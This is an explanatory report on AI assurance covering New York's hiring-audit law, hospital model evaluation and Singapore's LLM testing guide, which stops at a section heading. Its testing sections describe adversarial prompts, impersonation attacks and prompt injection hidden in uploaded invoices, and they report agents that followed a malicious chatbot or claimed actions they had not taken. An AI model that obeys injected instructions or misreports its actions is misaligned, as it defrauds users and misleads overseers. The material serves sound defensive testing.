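Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers in the city to use software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't set a threshold that the results must meet.

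The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

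*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from firms that hire graduates of one university, so it may not represent the whole city.

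These low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two firms could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the firm has ignored the law, concluded that it is exempt, or never used such a tool. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

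The published results looked very good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios (about 2 per cent) below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and taken it down before the study began. These findings are what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but the researchers could not prove that they were.

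Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. By the researchers' calculation, failing to comply could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm likewise avoids looking for problems because it may have to pay for what it finds.

The audit reports omitted about a fifth of all ratios because auditors could exclude any racial or ethnic group that made up less than 2 per cent of the data. This rule avoids unreliable figures from very small samples, but most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups. The law also leaves out disability. At the National Academies' workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that advocates who asked why were told it would be too hard to measure.

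In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists failings including incomplete documentation, inconsistent handling of complaints and few investigations on the city's own initiative.

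A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the audit's figures. City officials had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which may be partly because callers couldn't reach the right place. Only three of the 12 test calls that investigators made about the law did so.

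Two teams read the same documents, and one found 1 problem while the other found 17, which supports part of Power's objection. Neither count measures how the hiring tools treated applicants. The city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more checks that the city starts itself. These changes should make the law harder to ignore, but the city will still have no minimum ratio to enforce.

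The city has a similar problem with its own AI. A later state audit noted that the city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list makes oversight easier, but it doesn't show that the tools work.

### What hospitals say they evaluate

American hospitals provide broader evidence about what deployers do. Many use predictive AI built into their electronic health records, for example to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey that asked what share of these models each hospital had evaluated on data from its own patients or health system. The percentages below are for hospitals that use predictive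 AI.

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The 2024 figures of 82 per cent for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias include hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. A hospital with ten models could have tested one and still count towards both. The shares of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias, better indicate whether a patient is likely to encounter a model that the hospital has checked.

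A 2025 paper in the journal *Health Affairs* found lower figures, with 61 per cent of hospitals evaluating their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. These figures come from the 2023 survey and use a different definition from the 82 and 74 per cent, so they don't show that accuracy checks rose by 21 percentage points in a year. On the same definition, the share of hospitals evaluating at least a few models for accuracy rose by only two points. The clearer change was in the share evaluating all or most of their models, which rose by 8 points for accuracy and 13 for bias.

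In the survey, hospitals also reported who was accountable for evaluating models, and they could choose more than one answer. A committee or task force for predictive AI was the most common answer, at 66 per cent, and IT staff were the least common of the listed groups, at 41 per cent. This suggests that many hospitals had assigned accountability in the way the official guides recommend. It does not show that committees did the technical work, because a committee can be accountable for tests that IT staff or outside specialists run.

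An accountable committee did not guarantee that the person answering the survey knew whether the hospital's models had been tested. In 2024, respondents at 15 per cent of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and at 21 per cent they did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. These hospitals may well have tested their models, but if that person does not know, it is hard to see who would act on a bad result.

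Resources probably matter too. Among hospitals in a larger system, 76 per cent had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 per cent of independent hospitals. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to run local evaluations, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the *Health Affairs* paper. A small hospital that buys ready-made software may have the same written policy as a large one but nobody with the time or skill to run the tests.

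All these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded in 2024. The survey had no questions about how large the tests were, what they found or whether anyone switched off a model because of them. So it cannot show whether patients were safer in hospitals with a committee.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A careful process can still miss a problem that appears in use, as Amsterdam found with its Smart Check model. The city wanted a fairer way to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the city consulted experts, sought the views of a council representing welfare recipients and tested the model for bias. An early version wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the developers adjusted the training data to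 correct this.

The city then tried the model on real applications. The errors again fell unevenly, but on different groups, which neither the consultations nor the earlier tests had predicted. The city abandoned the project. A model whose errors fall evenly across groups on past cases may not do the same on new applicants.

The process was still of some use, because the city had decided to run a limited pilot, check for bias during it, and use the results to decide whether to keep the model. Without those decisions, the same bias might have gone unnoticed for years. The council had also objected to the whole idea, and the city could have saved itself some work by giving those objections more weight. But the city could not have learned from them which groups the model would wrongly flag.

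### What remains untested

The studies of factories and workplaces show that a required process can reduce harm on average, at least when it makes firms examine their own risks. The AI evidence supports only the narrower claim that processes can get organisations to name responsible people, run some tests and, in Amsterdam's case, act on the results. There appears to be no AI study like Bennear's, which compared similar organisations with and without a planning rule and measured the harm in both.

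*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outside experts to assess both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. The researchers tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, but the researchers did not try to establish that a better process causes better outcomes, which they say would require long-term studies across several fields.

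Such a study would be difficult but possible. Researchers could follow a few hundred insurers, some of which had to adopt a management standard before the others, and ask every insurer's chatbot the same set of customer questions each year. If error rates fell faster among the early adopters, that would be good evidence that the standard worked. New York's law could not provide this evidence, because nobody knows how many employers use the tools and employers can keep bad results private.

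An insurer can measure how many errors its chatbot makes, but until someone runs a study of this kind, it has no good way to estimate how much a new committee or certificate will reduce them.

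## What can a deployer test before launch without seeing inside the model?

The insurer can look for many of its chatbot's faults before any customer uses it. It can't see inside the language model, but it can examine the rest of the application. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers this kind of testing in detail. Under version 1.0, published in January 2026, a deployer chooses the risks that matter, sets thresholds, tests the application's outputs and components, and analyses the results.

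### The pilot behind the guide

IMDA based the guide partly on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it launched in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot matched 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport's customer chatbot and a bank's email generator. Under the pilot's ground rules, the exercise had to focus on technical testing, "not process compliance", and an outside firm had to run the tests.

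Most testers used a few hundred test cases, according to AI Verify Foundation, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The most common difficulty, which 13 of the 17 reported, was finding or creating suitable test data. Even a firm with plenty of old records may need an expert to add the correct answers.

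The organisers chose not to collect the test results, so the pilot can't show how many applications passed or how much safer the testing made them. It is better evidence that this kind of testing is affordable. Of the 17 applications, 16 were already live, 7 of them in beta or with a limited group of users, so most of these tests came later than the guide recommends. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the foundation has since set up for similar testing.

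### Choosing risks and setting thresholds

The guide covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts such as jailbreaks. To choose among them, a deployer lists what people will use the application for, then asks which risks apply to each use and which of those could do serious harm. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from their bills, put inaccuracy first. It also worried that the software might be manipulated into reporting zero emissions or might reveal customers' data.

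For the insurer, inaccuracy probably comes first too, because a customer may act on a wrong answer about cover. Bias would become more important if the chatbot started recommending which claims to pay.

The insurer then sets an acceptance threshold for each risk. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, offers public bodies a testing service called Litmus, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95 per cent safe responses. GovTech chose this figure assuming that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every clever attack. But a single failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

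For the most serious content, such as illegal material, IMDA recommends a threshold of zero failures. An application that meets this threshold has passed every known test but may still produce such content in an unusual case.

IMDA also lets deployers revise a threshold after testing if they document the evidence for doing so. For example, the insurer might accept more errors if it has decided that a claims handler will check every answer. This is reasonable, but deployers may again be tempted to fit the threshold to the score, so someone outside the project should approve any change that loosens it.

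### Testing the application's answers

Output testing evaluates only an application's final answers or actions. Each test needs a set of inputs, a metric and an evaluator, which may be a person, a fixed rule or an LLM judge (a language model that grades the outputs). The table gives one test for each risk.

| Risk | A test the insurer could run | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Ask questions to which claims handlers have written the correct answers | Precision: the share of statements in the replies that are correct |
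| Biased decisions | Submit pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's age | Decision-flip rate: the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes |
| Undesirable content | Send messages that might provoke abusive or dangerous replies | Violation rate: the share of replies that break the content rules |
| Data leakage | Put an invented phrase in a confidential document and try to make the chatbot repeat it | Leakage rate: the share of attempts that reveal the phrase |
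| Adversarial prompts | Combine forbidden requests with known ways of getting round safeguards | Attack success rate: the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal |

Long answers are hard to score because they can be partly right. IMDA suggests splitting each answer into single statements and checking them separately. Suppose a full answer about the burst pipe contains five facts, and the chatbot makes four statements, three of them correct. Its precision is three out of four, or 75 per cent, and its completeness is three out of five, or 60 per cent.

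The insurer should probably set a threshold for completeness as well as precision. IMDA says that a question-answering application may reasonably put precision first, since users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. That reasoning is less convincing for insurance, because a customer who has never heard of an exclusion won't know to ask about it.

The chatbot also needs to decline questions it can't answer. GovTech's free tool KnowOrNot builds questions from a set of documents, removes the relevant information one piece at a time and checks whether the model still answers. The insurer could remove the clause on flooring and ask about the kitchen floor, and the chatbot should then reply that it doesn't have the information.

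An application that refuses every request could get perfect scores on tests for undesirable content and leakage, so IMDA recommends adding legitimate requests and counting how many the application wrongly refuses. XSTest, a public test set, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. An insurance chatbot might properly refuse many of these because they have nothing to do with insurance, so the insurer would need its own examples, such as requests from a customer whose boiler exploded or who was threatened by a burglar.

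Leakage tests should cover different users and languages. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had an internal system that was supposed to show staff only the data they had permission to see. The testing firm Knovel Engineering checked it with seven accounts across four business areas. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas, and compared the replies with those authorised users received. In a separate test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot, safeguards that worked in English failed in Chinese.

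An adversarial prompt combines a goal, such as obtaining a customer's address, with a technique, such as claiming to be the branch manager, so testers can produce many prompts from a short list of goals. The testing firm AIDX started with 68 sensitive questions from Fourtitude, a supplier of customer-service chatbots. It used language models to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts, then applied ten attack techniques to those prompts.

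A fixed list of attacks still misses those that nobody thought to include. Red teaming can find some of them because the attacker, whether a person or a program, adapts to each reply. Neither method replaces ordinary security testing of the software and servers around the model.

### Two tests for biased decisions

If the insurer wants the chatbot to recommend whether to pay a claim at once or investigate it, a parity test can compare the results for different groups. To run the test, the insurer needs to know the correct decision for every test case and have enough cases in each group.

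The insurer might test its chatbot on 100 valid and 50 invalid claims from customers under 65, and on the same numbers from older customers. The chatbot might recommend paying 90 of the younger group's valid claims but only 75 of the older group's. It might also recommend paying five invalid claims from each group.

The chatbot would pay 90 per cent of valid claims from younger customers and 75 per cent of those from older customers (the true positive rate). It would pay 10 per cent of invalid claims from each group (the false positive rate). Older customers with valid claims would therefore be sent for investigation two and a half times as often as younger ones.

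The insurer has to choose which kind of equality matters most, because it generally can't have every kind at once. Suppose an improved chatbot recommended paying 90 per cent of valid claims and 10 per cent of invalid ones in both groups. If one group submitted 100 valid and 100 invalid claims, 90 of the chatbot's 100 recommendations to pay would be correct. If the other submitted 100 valid and 20 invalid claims, 90 of 92 would be correct, or about 98 per cent. The error rates would be equal, but a recommendation to pay would be more reliable for the second group.

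A perturbation test changes a detail that should make no difference and checks whether the model's decision changes. It is easier to run because the tester doesn't need to know the correct decision for each case. For example, an insurer could change the customer's age in a set of claims and count how many recommendations change. The insurer should also submit some claims twice without changing anything, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If 3 per cent of recommendations change when the age changes, and 3 per cent change when nothing does, the test has found no sign of age bias.

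Changing one word may not be enough, because other details can reveal the same characteristic. In Singapore, for instance, a CV that mentions completing National Service suggests the applicant is a male citizen. IMDA recommends varying these indirect clues too, along with combinations such as sex and caring responsibilities.

The testing firm Asenion used this approach on a tool that scores job interview answers, made by the Taiwanese company Mind Interview. Asenion created candidates of different races and sexes, gave them identical answers and compared their scores using the four-fifths rule. This isolates the effect of the demographic details, but it doesn't test whether the tool is fair to real candidates, whose way of speaking may differ between groups even when their answers are equally good.

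### Finding the faulty component

Output testing can show that an answer is wrong without showing why. Component testing can help find the cause by examining the parts of an application separately, or by running the application with and without one of them. It can also find faults behind correct answers. For example, an insurer's chatbot might search the policy documents, find nothing relevant and still guess correctly that burst pipes are covered.

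Document search is a good first thing to test. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model generates its answer from the passages the search finds. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student may fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one.

To test retrieval, the insurer records which passages the search returns for each question and compares them with those it should have returned. Suppose the question about the kitchen floor requires two clauses, one on escaping water and one on flooring, and the search returns five passages that include only the clause on escaping water. Recall is 50 per cent, because the search found one of the two clauses needed, and precision is 20 per cent, because only one of the five passages was relevant. IMDA suggests improving recall first, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is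 high and the answers are still poor, too much irrelevant text may be the cause.

The insurer tests generation by checking whether the passages given to the model support each statement in the answer. This property is called grounding, or faithfulness. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if the search found last year's policy. Changing the model would not help in that case, because the error came from the search.

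AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that test tools define faithfulness in two ways. Some check that the passages support the answer, and others check only that the passages don't contradict it. If the chatbot promises payment within five days and the policy doesn't mention timing, the answer fails the first check but passes the second, so the insurer would want the first.

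Filter failures need a different diagnosis. Many filters give each message a risk score and block those above a set level. If an abusive reply scored 0.6 and the filter blocks at 0.7, lowering the level to 0.5 would catch it but also block more harmless replies. If the reply scored 0.05, the filter failed to detect the abuse, and the insurer needs a better filter or a second one.

The insurer can test its system prompt by running the same questions with and without it. If leakage is hardly lower with the prompt, the confidentiality instructions have little effect. The insurer should repeat all the tests after changing the prompt, because fixing one fault can cause another.

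### Three checks on a hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that reads patients' medical reports, summarises the key facts and recommends follow-up care according to an established guideline. In the pilot, the testing firm SoftServe first compared the final summary and recommendation with those of a human expert. It then added two checks inside the application.

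The first added check compared the facts the language model extracted with the correct facts. The second applied the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to a recommendation, to the extracted facts.

As a simplified example, suppose a report records three growths, and the guideline calls for an early follow-up when there are three or more. If the application extracts two growths and recommends a later follow-up, it has applied the guideline correctly to the wrong count, so the fault is in the extraction. If it extracts three and still recommends a later follow-up, it has misapplied the guideline. If it extracts two and recommends an early follow-up, two mistakes have produced the right advice, and a test of the recommendation alone would count that as a success.

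The two added checks ran as ordinary Python scripts and did not need an LLM judge. They also avoided a weakness of general summary scores, which may weight every fact equally. The foundation notes that leaving out the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy could make an otherwise good summary useless.

This approach takes more work, because somebody has to establish the correct facts for each report. The hospital had historical records, but an expert still had to annotate them. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists getting continued support from busy experts as a challenge. The effort is easier to justify for medical advice than for a chatbot that gives opening hours.

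### Building and calibrating an LLM judge

People can grade 200 free-text answers, but 20,000 would take too long. Human reviewers and LLM judges were the most common evaluators in the pilot, and testers often used them together. Fixed rules are cheaper and more consistent when an answer has an exact form, such as a date or a policy number.

To build a judge, the insurer gives a language model the customer's question, the chatbot's answer, the correct answer if there is one, and instructions for grading. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation report, Shahul E.S. of the testing firm Ragas advises measuring one to three qualities. A pass-or-fail grade works well when the boundary is clear. For example, the insurer might instruct the judge to fail any answer that leaves out a relevant exclusion, which is more precise than asking whether the answer is good.

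Experts then grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's grades, and write down their reasons. Suppose claims handlers grade 200 answers, passing 160 and failing 40. The judge fails 30 of the 40 bad answers and 8 of the 160 good ones. It agrees with the handlers on 182 answers, or 91 per cent, but it has missed a quarter of the bad answers, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed 80 per cent of the time. The insurer should therefore look separately at how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

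The handlers' reasons help explain the disagreements. If the judge keeps passing answers that confuse "flood" with "escape of water", the insurer can add that distinction to its instructions, with examples. It should then test the revised judge on answers it did not use for the revisions, because the changes may only have improved grading on those 200 answers. Two handlers should also grade some of the same answers, because the judge can't be expected to match experts who disagree with each other.

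Even a well-calibrated judge makes mistakes, but the insurer can adjust its overall results for them using the statistical methods in the next section. Judges may also favour longer answers or give different grades on different runs. Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests. IMDA recommends that experts keep reviewing a sample of the judge's decisions, especially when the stakes are high.

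### Reading the results

A chatbot can pass a test overall and still have a serious problem with one topic. Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers 291 of 300 questions correctly, and six of its nine errors are among the 20 questions about lapsed policies. Its error rate is 3 per cent overall but 30 per cent on lapsed policies. The insurer could fix this before launch or stop the chatbot from answering questions on that topic.

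Someone should also read the failed answers, since two wrong answers may have different causes. The test itself may be at fault, because a bad judge can fail good answers. Starting with a small batch helps catch a faulty test before the insurer pays for thousands of runs.

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It also recommends repeating at least some tests to see how much the results vary. These numbers are practical starting points, and how many tests a particular safety claim needs is a separate statistical question.

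### Testing agents

An agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools, often in several steps. The insurer's chatbot is a simple agent because it can open a claim. IMDA has a separate governance framework for agents, which it updated in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The framework recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows company procedures, copes with errors and asks for human approval when required. It also recommends checking that the agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs.

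To test whether an agent completed a task, a deployer has to check more than the agent's final message. An insurer's chatbot may tell a customer that it has opened a claim when it hasn't, so the insurer has to look in its claims records. Singapore AISI recommends measuring whether an agent's reports match its actions.

The order of steps matters more for some tasks than others. The chatbot should always confirm a customer's identity before revealing personal details, so the insurer can test for that order. But it may not matter whether the chatbot looks up the policy or the claims history first. Singapore AISI suggests judging more open-ended agents by milestones and by the final state, such as whether the right record exists.

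Deployers also need to test whether agents obey instructions hidden in documents, a form of prompt injection. A customer might upload a repair invoice containing text that tells the agent to approve the payment. A filter that checks only customers' messages could miss it. The insurer can test for this by putting a harmless instruction in a test invoice and asking the agent to process the invoice as usual. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the document and not follow it. The insurer can repeat this with different documents and count how often the agent obeys.

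Google and several Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The agent sometimes visited other web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. In another test, agents helping people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. Their written reasoning suggested that they sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated all the information they had as required. Developers can try to correct these errors, although Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority cautions that such reasoning may not reflect why an agent acted as it did.

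The test environment should resemble the real one without exposing anyone to harm. The insurer could give the agent a copy of the claims system with invented customers and a payment tool that records requests but sends no money. The insurer should run each test several times, because the agent may act differently on each attempt.

### Testing a finished product

If the insurer had bought its chatbot ready-made, it could still run the tests in the table of five risks, because they need only inputs and outputs. It could ask its own questions about cover, submit matched pairs of claims and look for abusive replies or wrongful refusals. To test for leakage, it could create two test customers and try to obtain one's details from the other's account. If the product accepted uploaded documents, the insurer could also test whether the chatbot follows instructions hidden in them. It should agree any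 adversarial tests with the vendor first, since they may breach the contract or affect the vendor's other customers.

Without a programming interface, staff may have to type the questions by hand, which limits the number of tests. But even 50 questions based on past claims could reveal a common fault that the vendor's general tests missed. When the product reports an action, such as opening a claim, the insurer can check its own records to see whether it happened.

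The buyer usually can't see which passages the search returned, what score a filter gave or how the system prompt affects the answers. Citations help a little, and AI Verify Foundation's account of the Changi project recommends them because they make human review easier. At an insurer, for example, a claims handler could open the cited clause to check that it supports the answer. But if the answer leaves out an exclusion, the handler can't tell whether the search missed the clause or the model didn't use it. The vendor would have to investigate the cause, though the omission alone gives the insurer enough reason to delay the launch.

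## How many tests does it take to support a safety claim?

A chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong has about an 8 per cent chance of answering 50 test questions in a row correctly by luck. The insurer can run 50 tests in an afternoon, but before claiming that fewer than 1 per cent of answers are wrong, it needs to work out how likely a worse chatbot would be to produce the same result.

### When every test passes

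Suppose the insurer draws *n* questions at random from past customer messages, and the chatbot's failure rate on such questions is *p*. If the tests are independent, so that knowing one result doesn't help predict another, the chance that the chatbot passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The insurer can then find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out any rate below the bound.

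| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million conversations at that rate | Chance that this many tests would reveal a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 87% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The first two rows use IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic, and the next two use its minimum for a wider one. Tests of this size work well for finding common faults, but they are far too small to show that a failure is rare. For example, if the chatbot gets one burst-pipe question in ten wrong, 50 prompts will almost certainly reveal the fault.

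The bound also applies only to the 300 questions as a whole. If they cover ten topics equally, each topic has had 30 tests, and the failure rate on any one topic could be as high as 10 per cent.

### The 10,000-prompt figure

The same reasoning shows how many tests the insurer needs to have a good chance of seeing a failure at least once. If *C* is the probability it wants, then:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

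If a system fails 1 per cent of the time, it takes 299 tests to have a 95 per cent probability of seeing at least one failure. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 tests, and a rate of 0.01 per cent takes 29,956.

To have 99.99 per cent confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 92,100 prompts per risk category, calculated as ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999). A widely available figure of about 10,000 is wrong. It appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI, in the pilot report from AI Verify Foundation, and IMDA repeats it in a footnote to the Starter Kit.

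If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 63 per cent chance of finding it, so a tester would miss it more than a third of the time. The figure of 10,000 may have come from dividing 1 by the failure rate of 0.0001, which gives the number of prompts that would produce one failure on average.

The correction strengthens Mohiuddin and IMDA's point that testers can't find very rare failures by brute force. For the five risks in the Starter Kit, the insurer would need about 460,000 prompts.

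### When some tests fail

Most real tests produce a few failures. The insurer's chatbot answered 291 of 300 questions correctly, an error rate of 3 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. The chatbot got 6 of 20 questions about lapsed policies wrong, which gives an interval of about 15 to 52 per cent. That is too wide to show how serious the problem is, but even a 15 per cent error rate would justify fixing it.

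The interval matters when the insurer compares its score with an acceptance threshold. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent correct, below the chatbot's score of 97 per cent. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5 per cent would make nine or fewer errors in 300 questions about 6.5 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent cutoff for statistical significance, so the insurer has narrowly failed to show that its chatbot is better than the threshold.

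To meet that standard, the chatbot could make at most 1 error in 100 questions, 8 in 300 or 38 in 1,000. A smaller test therefore requires a higher score, which a good chatbot may not achieve. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3 per cent would have about a 45 per cent chance of passing the 300-question test and about a 94 per cent chance of passing the 1,000-question test.

Statisticians call this probability the test's power. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends choosing the number of questions and runs to balance power against cost. The network is a group of ten governments' AI bodies, including the EU's. The guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that use less compute count as good practice. For the insurer, the main expense is likely to be the claims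 handlers' time, because somebody has to write the correct answer to every extra question.

The insurer also can't claim a failure rate below 1 per cent by fixing the nine errors and then getting a perfect score on the same 300 questions, because its engineers changed the chatbot with those questions in mind. The second test needs new questions, though the old ones are still useful for checking that the faults haven't come back.

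### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The calculations so far are valid only if the grading is right. If an LLM judge grades the answers, the insurer needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good answers it passes. The insurer estimates both by comparing the judge's grades with those of its claims handlers. The International Network describes this comparison, on a representative sample, as one of the most important steps in moving from human to automated grading.

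The judge flags most of the bad answers and a few of the good ones, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6 per cent of the chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected failure rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9 per cent. In 1,000 answers, about 39 are bad, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 good answers, so nearly half of the 60 flagged answers are good.

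The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity, because most of the answers are good and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would be 1.3 per cent, and if it were 0.99, 6.3 per cent. A few dozen good answers aren't enough to distinguish between these values, so the insurer should calibrate the judge on several hundred and include this uncertainty in its final interval. A negative corrected rate usually means that the specificity estimate is too low for the answers in the test, or that the sample is too small.

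Handlers could reread every answer the judge flags, which would remove the false alarms but would not catch the bad answers the judge misses. If they found no real failures among the flagged answers in a test of 300, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 per cent divided by the judge's sensitivity of 0.80, or 1.25 per cent.

### Near-duplicates and repeated runs

A test set often contains fewer independent tests than prompts. The insurer could write 30 questions and have a language model reword each one in ten ways to get 300 prompts. But a chatbot that confuses "flood" with "escape of water" will probably fail all ten versions of the same question.

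Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each question has *m* versions, *n* prompts have an effective sample size of *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is 0 when versions of the same question are no more alike in their results than different questions, and 1 when they always pass or fail together. With 10 versions of each question and a *ρ* of 0.6, the 300 prompts count as about 47 independent tests. If the model passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 6 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent the insurer might have assumed.

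Running the same prompt many times causes the same problem. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how consistently models reported the objects in a picture when asked again, and found intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.98 for objects that were present. At those values, 30 questions run ten times each provide as much information as 31 to 47 independent tests. A text chatbot may behave differently, so the insurer would have to estimate the correlation from its own runs.

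The same work compared repeated calls on tasks where a model must pick a point on a screen. When GPT-6.1 picked the wrong point, a second call to it gave the same point 83 per cent of the time, while a call to a different model did so 39 per cent of the time. The insurer should not treat two matching answers from its chatbot as confirmation that they are correct. A different model would be a better check, though it would still share some of the errors.

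Repeated runs also show whether a chatbot fails the same questions each time. Two chatbots could both have an error rate of 3 per cent, with one always failing the same 9 questions out of 300 and the other failing each question 3 per cent of the time. A single run can't distinguish them. The insurer might fix the first by correcting a few documents, but it would have more trouble with the second, because a customer could get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one to the same question on Tuesday.

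NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 work on evaluation statistics, gives a real example of this difference. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions.

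In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. An insurer that switches to a cheaper model should therefore test the new model's consistency.

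These scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. They found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. If the insurer lets customers upload photographs of the damage, it should test those separately.

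### Random samples and red teaming

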